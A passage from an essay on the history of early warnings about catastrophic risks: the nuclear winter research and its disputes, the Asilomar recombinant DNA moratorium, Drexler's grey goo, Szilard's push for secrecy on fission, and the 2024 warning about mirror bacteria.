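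A second group did. It had been re-examining an official 1975 study and added smoke after hearing of Crutzen and Birks's work. The resulting paper, Turco, Toon and colleagues' *Nuclear winter* (1983), is usually called TTAPS, after the initials of its five authors, who included the astronomer Carl Sagan. They adapted models of volcanic eruptions that treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds or seasons, and used them to simulate wars of 100 to 25,000 megatons. In the baseline case of 5,000 megatons, fires produced 225 million tonnes of smoke, about half of it from ordinary urban and suburban fires and a third from burning countryside. Temperatures in the interior of the northern continents fell to about −23°C. In many of the larger wars, average light levels dropped to a few percent of normal.

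Some of the small wars also had severe climatic effects if the bombs fell on cities. Sagan (1983) argued in a separate essay that because a nuclear war could bring on a "global climatic catastrophe", governments should cut their arsenals below the level that could cause one. He put that level at a small percentage of the strategic weapons then in existence.

Better models predicted less extreme cold. In *Nuclear Winter Reappraised*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1986, the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported three-dimensional simulations with much milder cooling, closer to autumn than to winter. The oceans in their model kept the continents warmer, and rain washed out part of the smoke. They judged the chance of a global apocalypse to be vanishingly low, but warned that the climatic effects, combined with fallout, ozone loss and the breakdown of basic services,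 might still threaten more people than the explosions themselves. A panel of the National Academies had reached broadly similar figures in 1985. It assumed explosions totalling 6,500 megatons and 180 million tonnes of smoke, with a range of 20 to 650 million tonnes across its scenarios. In the models it used, the land cooled by 10 to 20°C within about three weeks.

A drop of 10°C in July can ruin a grain harvest, so the correction mattered less than the argument over the word "winter" suggests. In 1990 the TTAPS group wrote in *Climate and Smoke* that later assessments had reaffirmed the basic physics. The group was judging its own work, but the 1985 panel and the international teams of the 1980s had also accepted the mechanism, while disputing the size of its effect.

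Nuclear winter may be the most lethal effect of nuclear weapons, but it was first estimated 37 years after they were first used. The discovery came too late to affect the decision to build them, and could only influence how many to keep and where to aim them.

### From warheads to famine

Any forecast of nuclear winter is a chain of estimates, each of which depends on the one before. The first is the number of warheads used. The 2025 review proposes four scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and assumes that a country would fire about half of its stockpile. Even the largest scenario is far smaller than the wars studied in the 1980s. The number is still guesswork, because it depends on what a few leaders would do in a crisis. The choice of targets also depends on those leaders, and a warhead that hits a missile silo in farmland will produce much less soot than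 one detonated over a city centre.

The flash of a nuclear explosion ignites paper, cloth and wood kilometres away, and the blast that follows breaks gas lines and knocks over whatever is burning. If enough fires merge, they form a firestorm, in which a single column of rising air draws in wind from all sides and nearly everything combustible burns. In 1965, researchers drew on the experience of the Second World War to list the conditions for a firestorm: at least half of the buildings alight at once over more than 1.3 square kilometres, a light wind, and at least 39 kilograms of fuel per square metre. The fuel figure is simply the estimate for Hiroshima, which had the least fuel per square metre of the recognized firestorms. Nagasaki had less to burn, and hills shielded parts of the city, so its fire was about a quarter as large as Hiroshima's.

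The National Academies note that most climate studies assume every detonation starts a mass fire, which the Academies consider unlikely. One survey found that American cities contain an average of only 14 to 21 kilograms of burnable material per square metre, although city centres hold several times as much.

The soot from a fire is the product of four numbers: the area burned, the fuel per square metre, the share of that fuel that burns, and the soot produced per kilogram burned. TTAPS, for example, assumed that 230,000 square kilometres of towns and suburbs would burn, with 30 kilograms of fuel per square metre, or 6.9 billion tonnes in total. It assumed that half of this fuel would burn and that 3.4 percent of the burned part would turn into smoke, which gives about 117 million tonnes. If each of the four numbers were too high by a factor of two, the result would be sixteen times too high.

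The last of the four is particularly uncertain. Burning forests give off about 0.5 grams of black carbon, the light-absorbing part of smoke, for each kilogram of fuel. Measurements on burning buildings average nearly 8 grams, but most come from small experimental fires. Toon and his colleagues used 20 grams in their recent work on nuclear war.

Soot has little effect on the climate unless it reaches the stratosphere, a dry layer that begins between 7 and 20 kilometres up, where it can stay for years. In the lower atmosphere, rain removes it within about a week. According to the 2025 review, the world's wildfires emit 2 to 4 million tonnes of black carbon a year, about as much as some estimates for a war between India and Pakistan, but they don't cause a winter because most of the soot stays low. The smoke over Hamburg in July 1943 reached 9 to 12 kilometres. Dark particles also absorb sunlight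 and warm the air around them, which then rises and can carry them higher.

The Australian wildfires of 2019–20 provided a natural test of this link. Satellites tracked their smoke as it rose from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March. The National Academies compared satellite estimates of the smoke at the ground and in the stratosphere, and calculated that 28 percent of it reached the stratosphere, with a margin of error stretching from 1 to 55 percent. A model reproduced the plume's rise with particles that were only 2.5 percent black carbon, whereas some simulations of nuclear war assume pure black carbon, which would climb faster, stay longer and cool the earth more.

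The loss of sunlight and warmth from a given amount of soot in the stratosphere is the best-understood part of the chain. Volcanic eruptions have shown how the climate responds to particles in the stratosphere, and the National Academies call the ability to simulate the climate system "relatively robust". In 2007 Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and his colleagues used a climate model to simulate the effects of 5 million tonnes of black carbon. In the simulation, the global average temperature fell by 1.25°C and rainfall by about 10 percent, and the cooling lasted roughly ten years. The oceans' response is less certain because most of the work relies on one model.

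The effects on harvests and famine are again uncertain. Crop scientists have studied gradual warming for decades but have hardly studied sudden cooling, and they cannot simply reverse the warming results to predict its effects. If harvests failed, whether people starved would depend on food stocks, trade and whether governments shared food or hoarded it.

LA-602 used a worst-case calculation to settle whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the air, but nobody can settle the question of nuclear winter that way. The predicted outcome ranges from billions of people dying of hunger, if one takes the pessimistic value at each step in the causal chain, to a regional war barely altering the climate, if one takes the optimistic values.

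### Does a burning city put its soot into the stratosphere?

The sharpest dispute concerns a war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 weapons about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Toon and his colleagues assumed in 2007 that each weapon would burn 13 square kilometres of a densely populated city, as happened at Hiroshima. They estimated the fuel in the burned area from its population, at about 11 tonnes per person. Robock's group took its figure of 5 million tonnes of soot from this work.

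In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fire instead of assuming one. They modelled flames and rising smoke in a generic US suburb and scaled the result up to 100 detonations. Most of the soot stayed below 12 kilometres. Only about 0.2 million tonnes rose higher, and the changes in temperature, sunlight and rainfall were too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. The group assumed that all the carbon in the burning fuel became soot, which greatly exaggerates the amount, so they regarded their figure as a worst case for the fuel available.

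Robock, Toon and colleagues replied in 2019 that the simulated fire could not grow into a firestorm because an American suburb holds far less fuel than the middle of an Indian or Pakistani city. The simulation also covered only about 40 minutes, while Hiroshima burned for hours. Later work by other groups supports their further point that water vapour gives off heat as it condenses in a plume, which can raise the smoke by several kilometres.

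The two groups largely agree about the climate but disagree about how much would burn. When Reisner's team put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere of their own model, surface temperatures fell by up to 2°C. At Toon's 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, producing that much soot would require burning about 250 million tonnes of fuel. Reisner's fiercest simulated fires made 3.7 million tonnes of soot by turning practically all their fuel into it, so they burned only about 4 million tonnes of fuel, less than a sixtieth as much.

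Neither amount looks typical of a South Asian city. Spread over a hundred burned areas of 13 square kilometres each, 250 million tonnes comes to roughly 190 kilograms per square metre, close to the highest estimate for Hamburg in 1943. A survey of homes in Kanpur, in northern India, found an average of 30 kilograms per square metre of floor. Such homes would have to stand six storeys high with no streets between them to reach 190 kilograms per square metre of ground, although warehouses, factories and fuel depots would add to the total. The lower amount is based on a leafy suburb, which is a poor stand-in for Karachi or Delhi. The true figure probably lies between the two, and the effects across that range run from no detectable change in the weather to a serious famine.

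A 2020 study by Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at the Livermore laboratory fits this reading. They varied the intensity of the fires and found that the smoke had negligible effects on the climate when it rose only 2 to 4 kilometres. The effects grew as hotter fires sent more smoke to the upper part of the lower atmosphere, from where it can rise further on its own. Measuring how much combustible material the likely target cities contain would do more to resolve the question than another climate model.

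### Billions of deaths, and extinction

Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues published the best-known estimate of the famine in *Nature Food* in 2022. They ran a climate model for six amounts of soot in the stratosphere, from 5 to 150 million tonnes. They then used the resulting weather in models of ocean fisheries and of maize, rice, soybean and wheat crops to estimate the calories available in each country once people had eaten their stores. They estimate that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia, nearly all from hunger within about two years.

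The estimate of 2 billion is for a war that produces at least 37 million tonnes of soot, from at least 250 weapons of about 100 kilotons each. For the war with a hundred small bombs, which produces 5 million tonnes, the study's estimate is about a quarter of a billion people without food.

Xia and colleagues assumed that international trade in food stops, which leaves many people in grain-importing countries to starve, though some trade might well survive. They also left out most of what farmers could do to adapt, such as planting hardier crops. Both choices make the estimated death toll too high, but others make it too low. The study assumes that within each country nobody eats more than they need while others starve, and it ignores shortages of fuel and fertilizer and the damage from extra ultraviolet light. These errors do not obviously cancel out. The largest doubt is about the amount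 of soot, which the study takes as given. If Reisner's group is right about how cities burn, the smaller wars would never put as much soot into the stratosphere as the study assumes.

Even the worst of these results, with 5 billion dead, is far from extinction, because well over a billion people would remain alive. In the study, Australia and New Zealand could still feed themselves in most scenarios, although refugees might change that. In 1983, however, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and colleagues wrote in a companion to the TTAPS paper that human extinction could not be excluded after a large war. The Pulitzer Center includes this claim in its account of what the public heard that year. Ehrlich and his colleagues claimed only that extinction was possible, based on severe cooling that models soon reduced and on arsenals much larger than today's.

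A case for extinction would need a further mechanism that killed the survivors in the least affected places, and none of the crop or climate studies describes one. Permanent collapse is harder to dismiss, because Baum and colleagues have doubts about recovery. Nuclear winter models cover only ten or twenty years, so they can't show whether society would eventually recover.

### The reviews of 2025 and 2027

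The National Academies' 2025 review did not settle the dispute over soot because it included no modelling of its own. It also left out radioactive fallout and did not connect any of its four war scenarios to an outcome, so it contains no estimate of cooling or deaths for a war fought today. It criticises both sides. Toon's figure for soot per kilogram is 2.6 times the average measured for burning buildings. Reisner's assumption that all the carbon becomes soot is even more extreme, though it errs by overstating the danger. The National Academies recommend that different groups run their models on identical inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists have long done for global warming. They observe that uncertainty grows along the whole causal chain and is especially large for fires and human behaviour.

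Their report also shows that researchers are still finding new effects. Soot warms the stratosphere as it absorbs sunlight, by as much as 80°C at some heights in simulations of a regional war, and the heat speeds up reactions that destroy ozone. Smoke particles can also activate chlorine, which destroys more ozone. This surprised chemists, who discovered it 75 years after Hiroshima, and only because the Australian fires were large enough to reveal it. No published simulation of a nuclear war yet includes the chlorine reaction.

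The next assessment will come from the United Nations. The General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel on 24 December 2024, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. The panel's remit is wider than the American review's because it covers radiation as well as climate, farming, health and the world economy. The UN's last comparable study dates from 1988. The panel's 21 members met in Geneva in September 2026 and must report to the Assembly in 2027.

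Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only China voted for the panel. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it, and the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea abstained, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*.

Both sides of the soot dispute have reason to watch how the panel works. New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact* reports that its members include Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos, who co-wrote Reisner's reply to Robock. Tomonaga, the deputy chair and a survivor of the atomic bombings, told reporters that the panel hoped to show "that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race", according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*. No model of nuclear winter has found that humanity would die out, and announcing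 this conclusion before the work is done makes it easier for governments to ignore the panel if it confirms that a famine would kill hundreds of millions.

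## Recombinant DNA and self-copying nanomachines: two early warnings in hindsight

The warning about nuclear winter came after the warheads had been built. But in the 1970s molecular biologists warned about their own experiments before anyone was harmed, and in 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned about machines that nobody could yet build. Both warnings concerned things that copy themselves, so a tiny accident might grow into a huge one. Neither disaster has happened, which could mean that the precautions worked or that the danger was never real.

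### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Around 1970, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg wanted to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put the same hybrid DNA into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that would copy the DNA each time it divided. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut.

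In June 1971 Mertz described the plan while taking a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack feared that the bacteria might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread genes that cause cancer. Berg was indignant at first, but that autumn he postponed putting the virus's DNA into bacteria. In 1972 his laboratory joined that DNA to bacterial genes, but only in a test tube.

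Some evidence about SV40 already existed, because several million people had accidentally received the virus in contaminated early polio vaccine. In January 1973 about 100 scientists reviewed the data at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They saw no change in cancer rates among the vaccinated and no proof that any virus then under study caused cancer in humans. This was only mildly reassuring, because nobody had yet searched thoroughly.

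Meanwhile the technique became easy. Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA at one sequence and leaves "sticky" ends, so that any two pieces cut with it will join. In 1973 Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used it to splice two plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria pass to one another, and grew the result in *E. coli*. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Berg said that this "made it possible for anybody to do anything". When scientists rang him for materials, he asked whether they had considered the dangers of their plans and found that they had not. John Morrow, a student in Berg's own laboratory, secretly helped Boyer and Cohen clone frog genes. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces both the fear and the excitement of those years to the experiments that Mertz and Morrow planned,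 carried out or abandoned.

### The halt of 1974

Participants at a conference in June 1973 voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten others, including Baltimore, Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, published a letter titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories wrote that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the halt would delay or perhaps prevent some worthwhile research.

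Everyone complied with the moratorium. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. It could not last, though, because scientists had to run the experiments that might be dangerous to find out whether they were.

About 150 molecular biologists from 13 countries met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide how to resume the research, and 16 journalists attended. Watson had changed his mind since signing the letter and wanted the moratorium lifted without detailed restrictions. Sydney Brenner of Cambridge asked whether anyone in the room believed the work could be done with no hazard at all. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained how courts might hold the scientists liable for an accident, which Berg recalled "put the fear of God into the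 audience". Berg and the other organizers wrote a statement overnight. When he called for a vote on it the next day, only four or five people opposed it, among them Watson and Cohen.

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommends that scientists choose among four levels of containment according to the estimated risk of an experiment.

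| Level | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no eating or smoking; cotton-plugged pipettes |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes; DNA from cold-blooded animals | No pipetting by mouth; staff-only access; safety cabinets for work that makes a spray |
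| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses and warm-blooded animals | Gloves; lower air pressure inside than outside; bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Organisms that might cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks; showers on leaving; filtered or incinerated exhaust air; rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The statement deferred a few experiments that were too dangerous for any of these levels. They included cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that make a harmful product.

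The weakened bacteria were the most original idea. A strain that cannot survive outside the laboratory should die even if someone's carelessness lets it past the air locks and gloves. Berg and colleagues expected such strains to make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude". They also wrote that protection should be strictest at the start and change as people learned more.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the conference ended and issued full guidelines in June 1976. Participants at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, saw no serious risk that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could turn into a dangerous gut pathogen. The NIH loosened the rules at the end of 1978, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern.

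### What the precautions achieved

Twenty years after the conference, two of its organizers, Berg and Singer (1995), conceded in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the scientists who had seen no risk in such experiments had been right. They reported that biologists had done millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. Research had also shown that genes move between species in nature, so laboratory experiments were not breaking a natural barrier between species.

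Most of those experiments took place after the NIH had relaxed its rules, so containment cannot explain this record. The precautions probably prevented no harm in ordinary gene cloning. The record is less informative about the experiments that the conference deferred, because few laboratories have handled the most dangerous pathogens and toxins without strict safeguards.

Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for an institute that works on risks from AI, asked whether the measures would have been worthwhile even if the danger had not been real. She found that most would not have been, but that laboratory safety was an exception. Biochemists had been moving into microbiology without learning to handle germs, and some pipetted viruses by mouth on open benches. Berg and the geneticist George Church both later named better physical precautions among Asilomar's most important results.

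In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg gave the most weight to public trust, arguing that people believed the scientists because the scientists had raised the alarm about their own work, at some personal sacrifice. He and Singer also counted it a success that Congress never passed a restrictive law.

The events of 1976 to 1978 fit this account badly. When Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, warned of monsters and incurable diseases, and the city council imposed its own three-month moratorium. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research. Berg called the whole exercise "nightmarish and disastrous" at the time. Watson thought the scientists had brought this on themselves by a "tactical mistake", and compared their fears to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s.

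Watson was right that the warning set off the backlash. But the technique was spreading so fast that the public would soon have heard of it anyway, perhaps from a critic or after a minor accident, and the scientists would then have had to explain why they had kept quiet. David Baltimore, another organizer, still believes things would have gone much worse without the conference. Nobody can test that claim, and the organizers were judging their own work. The setback to the field is easier to estimate. The halt lasted seven months, and by 1980 the NIH was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects. When Boyer's company, Genentech, went public that October, its shares immediately doubled in price.

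Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during the controversy, objected to judging the conference by what came later, whether the hazards that never appeared or the enormous benefits that did. It seems fairer to judge it by what people knew at the time. In 1974 informed people disagreed about whether a cancer-causing gut bacterium was possible, the experiments that might create one were months away, and a short pause would do little harm.

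### Grey goo

Drexler's warning in *Engines of Creation* (1986) concerned machines much further off. He imagined "assemblers", devices about the size of a virus that would build things by putting molecules in place one by one. An assembler that could build anything could also build another assembler. Drexler supposed that a self-copying machine, or replicator, would contain about a billion atoms and place a million of them per second, so that it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, a little under 17 minutes. Starting from one machine, the number after *t* seconds is

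N = 2^(t/1000)

At one doubling every 1,000 seconds, a single machine would double 36 times in ten hours, producing 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, machines. If the atoms are mostly carbon, each machine weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms. Together they would weigh a tonne after 66 doublings, in about 18 hours, and as much as the earth after 138 doublings, in a little over 38 hours.

This is ordinary exponential growth with a very short doubling time, and Drexler said that the chemicals would run out long before the machines outweighed the earth. Bacteria can double in about 20 minutes, but food shortages and predators limit their numbers. The danger therefore depends on whether a machine could feed itself outdoors better than living things do. Drexler thought that engineered "bacteria" might be tough enough to spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. He called this the "gray goo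 problem".

In 2000 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas showed that heat would limit how fast self-copying nanomachines could consume the biosphere. Taking molecules apart and reassembling them releases energy, and a swarm that ate the biosphere in days would warm the air so much that people would notice early. By his estimate, a swarm slow enough to add only about 4°C would need about 20 months. That would leave time to respond if a defense were available.

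Researchers also disagreed about whether such machines are possible. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that mechanical fingers would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler replied that cells already build with molecular machines. Cells show that self-copying from raw materials is possible with proteins in water, but they don't show that a hardier machine made of other materials could do the same.

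*Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a large public when *Wired* magazine published it in April 2000. Joy grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because the products of all three might copy themselves. He pointed out that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large installations, but small groups might one day build self-copying weapons with knowledge alone. He therefore proposed "relinquishment", or giving up research into technologies that are too dangerous. Von Neumann's objections to bans apply fully here, because relinquishment would have to be worldwide and permanent, and it would cover research with many other uses.

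In July 2004, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published the report *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies*. It found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future and discussed grey goo in an annex. It treated nanoparticles and carbon nanotubes as a greater concern. Manufacturers were already making them, and their small size might make them harmful to the lungs or the environment. The report recommended that regulators treat them as new substances even when the same chemical was already in use in a larger form.

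A month earlier, Drexler had published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. In the abstract, which Boing Boing (2004) reprinted, they argued that nanotechnology-based manufacturing systems need "no ability to move about, use natural resources, or undergo incremental mutation". The center's *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* describes a tabletop factory that could copy itself in an hour. Production could still double quickly, but the factory would depend on its owner for power and refined chemicals and would stop without them. This is close to Brenner's solution for bacteria, which was to use strains that could not survive outside the laboratory.

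The paper showed that there was no commercial reason to build a free-living replicator, but not that nobody would build one on purpose. Drexler accepted that the laws of physics allow such a replicator. Nobody has come close to building an artificial nanomachine of this kind.

Drexler came to regret the phrase "grey goo". In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he complained that talk of runaway machines had hampered rational debate about nanotechnology and drawn attention away from serious issues such as the choice of research paths and strategic competition between countries. He had an interest in saying so, because grey goo had become an argument against his own programme. But his complaint is more credible because he had issued the warning himself, and authors seldom volunteer that their best-known idea did damage.

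### The case for early discussion

The argument for speaking early is that it may be impossible to learn from some mistakes or correct them. People learn to manage most technologies by making mistakes, as they did with bridges, boilers and aircraft, but a disaster that kills everyone leaves nobody to learn from it. A self-copying organism could leave almost as little chance to correct a mistake, since a single release might be impossible to undo.

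Rules also take years to write. Almost exactly five years passed between Pollack's telephone call and the NIH guidelines, in a small field whose leaders knew each other and depended largely on one funder. Agreement among rival companies or hostile governments would probably take longer.

The remaining part is a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, industries, jobs and habits depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. Nuclear weapons had reached this late stage when research on smoke began, since two superpowers had already built their defences around them. Recombinant DNA was still at the early stage, and Berg thought the conference succeeded partly because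 it settled the matter before entrenched opposition or large economic interests had formed. He doubted the same method would work for later disputes over stem cells or modified crops.

Collingridge advised people to make decisions they could easily reverse, rather than try harder to predict. The Asilomar rules fit this advice well because they were strict at first and easy to relax, and Berg and Singer recommended the same approach for other hazards. But a government that can reverse a rule may not be able to reverse the release of an organism that spreads by itself. In such cases, keeping the decision reversible means not making the organism yet.

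### Crowding out and false alarms

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann attacked this type of early discussion about nanotechnology and human enhancement. He objected that a speaker begins with a possibility ("if molecular manufacturing works") and goes on to its consequences ("then we must decide who controls it"). The listener starts to worry about the consequences and forgets the "if", although nobody has shown that the possibility is likely. In a passage quoted in Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, Nordmann adds that "ethical concern is a scarce resource", which people should not use on incredible futures while present developments need it.

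Grey goo is the best example for Nordmann's argument. Drexler himself agreed that it had diverted attention, and the nanoparticles that worried the Royal Society were already leaving factories. Yet concern about one risk does not always reduce concern about another. The British government commissioned the Royal Society's report in June 2003, shortly after newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. The government may well have wanted such a report anyway, but the far-fetched fear did not prevent it and may have helped bring it about.

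Recombinant DNA supports his argument less well. The organizers of Asilomar largely followed the policy he would later recommend. They considered only the experiments of the next few years and left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people, which Berg defended on the ground that these were still far off. But in the early 1970s the Soviet Union was already setting up a secret programme to apply the new genetics to weapons. Discussing weapons openly at Asilomar might not have stopped it, but a policy of ignoring incredible futures depends on knowing which ones are incredible, and some of the best biologists in the world misjudged this.

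A related objection is that false alarms waste effort and teach the public to ignore the next warning. How much this matters depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the fraction of the risk that a precaution removes, and *C* what the precaution costs. It is worth taking if

p × r × L > C

Suppose a line of research has a one in 1,000 chance of starting an epidemic that kills a million people, and a pause to design containment would halve this chance. The pause would save 500 lives on average. Yet 999 of every 1,000 such alarms would be false, so a false alarm by itself is poor evidence that someone was wrong to raise it.

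The two cases differ most in *r* and *C*. In 1974 there were particular experiments to postpone, and postponing them cost little. In 1986 nobody had a replicator to contain, so a warning could hardly reduce the risk, and the action that Joy later proposed would have been hugely expensive. However, the formula doesn't supply *p*, and a large enough *L* can make almost any action seem justified, which is Nordmann's complaint in another form. The best defence is to ask for a mechanism that specialists can test. The biologists had one and could check it within a few years, but no experiment could yet test Drexler's.

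### Silence as a policy

An early warning can also do harm if its description of a danger shows someone how to cause it. This is an example of an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. The 1974 letter named antibiotic resistance and toxins as dangerous things to put into bacteria, and anyone who wanted a weapon could read it. But journals had already published the method, and the idea of a more resistant germ was hardly obscure, so careless colleagues probably learned much more from the letter than malicious ones did. Biologists again faced the question of whether a warning might do harm in 2024, when some of them published one about mirror bacteria, organisms made of mirror-image molecules. Nobody can yet build such bacteria.

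Time's *Doomsday* found only one precedent for the biologists' self-restraint, a request by a few physicists in 1939 that their colleagues stop publishing atomic data. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard led the campaign. In 1934 he had patented the nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons from one nuclear reaction trigger further reactions. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past efforts to reduce risk, notes that he foresaw its use in explosives and by 1936 had persuaded the British military to keep the patent secret.

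In January 1939 physicists learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them. A bomb was possible only if each split released enough new neutrons to keep the reaction going, and Szilard did not want Germany to find out if it did. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, asking him to withhold any evidence of this, and he pressed Enrico Fermi and others in the United States to do the same. In March both Szilard's group in New York and Joliot-Curie's detected these neutrons. The Americans hesitated to publish, but Joliot-Curie published, and in April his group printed an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per split. The figure was too high, but it suggested that a chain reaction would work. Within days physicists in Germany had written to their government about it. The Americans then gave up on secrecy and published too.

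The second attempt, in 1940, went better. War had begun, and American journals agreed to send papers on uranium to a committee that could hold them back. Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe got a discouraging result from graphite that was not pure enough, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's error mattered, but publishing Fermi's figure would have helped to correct it. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer printed anything on fission, concluded that the United States was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

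Szilard's policy needed conditions that are hard to meet: a single missing number had to matter a great deal, perhaps a few dozen people could measure it, and all of them had to cooperate. Berg's situation was almost the reverse. He feared accidents in laboratories all over the world, and colleagues could avoid dangerous experiments only if someone told them which experiments were dangerous.

Szilard withheld the danger from the public but discussed it with a government. In the summer of 1939 he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the bomb. After the moratorium of 1974 had begun, Berg studied Einstein's letter for a precedent that could guide the biologists, but according to Distillations he found none. Szilard's choice to keep the 1939 discussion from the public limited him in July 1945, when he wanted to stop the United States from using the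 bomb on Japanese cities. He collected about 70 signatures from scientists on a petition to President Truman, but the bomb was still secret, and he could not take his case to anyone outside the project.

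## Mirror bacteria: a warning before the organism can be made

Many molecules, called chiral molecules, exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but no rotation turns one into the other. Living things use almost exclusively one form of each. Their proteins consist of "left-handed" amino acids, and their DNA and RNA contain "right-handed" sugars. Nobody knows why life uses this combination.

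A mirror bacterium would be a cell built entirely from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Nobody can make one yet. In December 2024, 38 scientists asked that nobody do so without compelling evidence that it would be safe, because they feared it could infect people, animals and plants that had no working defence against it. They thought making one was at least ten years off, whereas the biologists who halted gene splicing in 1974 were months away from the experiments that worried them.

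Handedness matters because biological molecules work by fitting together. An enzyme that cuts ordinary DNA cannot bind to mirror-image DNA. People can taste left-handed glucose but get no energy from it, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Inside a mirror bacterium, all the parts would fit one another, so on its own it would live and divide like its ordinary counterpart. A mirror bacterium could not evolve from existing life, because all the molecules would have to be reversed at once, and evolution changes organisms a little at a time.

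### Why some biologists wanted one

The body's enzymes can hardly break down mirror molecules, which makes them useful in medicine but might also make a mirror cell dangerous. A mirror drug could last longer and provoke less of an immune reaction. Chemists have to build such molecules artificially, and some teams hoped that mirror bacteria would produce them instead, as Nautilus reports. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis used their book *Regenesis* to propose an industrial biology that no virus could infect and that would not interact with the rest of life. Church later signed the 2024 warning.

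Public agencies funded early work on mirror cells. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted "to design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Chinese and European agencies supported related work. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, researchers recall that they started working on a mirror cell around 2018, when they helped launch a network for building synthetic cells.

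A 1992 letter in *Science* had already warned that mirror organisms would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life" and urged chemists to think this through before they began. The American grant came 27 years later, so the letter seems to have had little effect. It was a short remark about a remote possibility, and nobody had yet worked out what such a cell would eat or how an immune system would respond to it.

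### The argument of December 2024

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) presented that analysis in *Science*, alongside a 299-page technical report. Its 38 authors included immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists and synthetic biologists, and two of the 38 were Nobel laureates. Creating mirror bacteria had been a long-term goal for some of them, and most say they were sceptical of the danger at first. Their change of mind deserves some weight, since scientists seldom argue against their own projects. But the number of signatures is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who examined the question and remained sceptical would not have signed.

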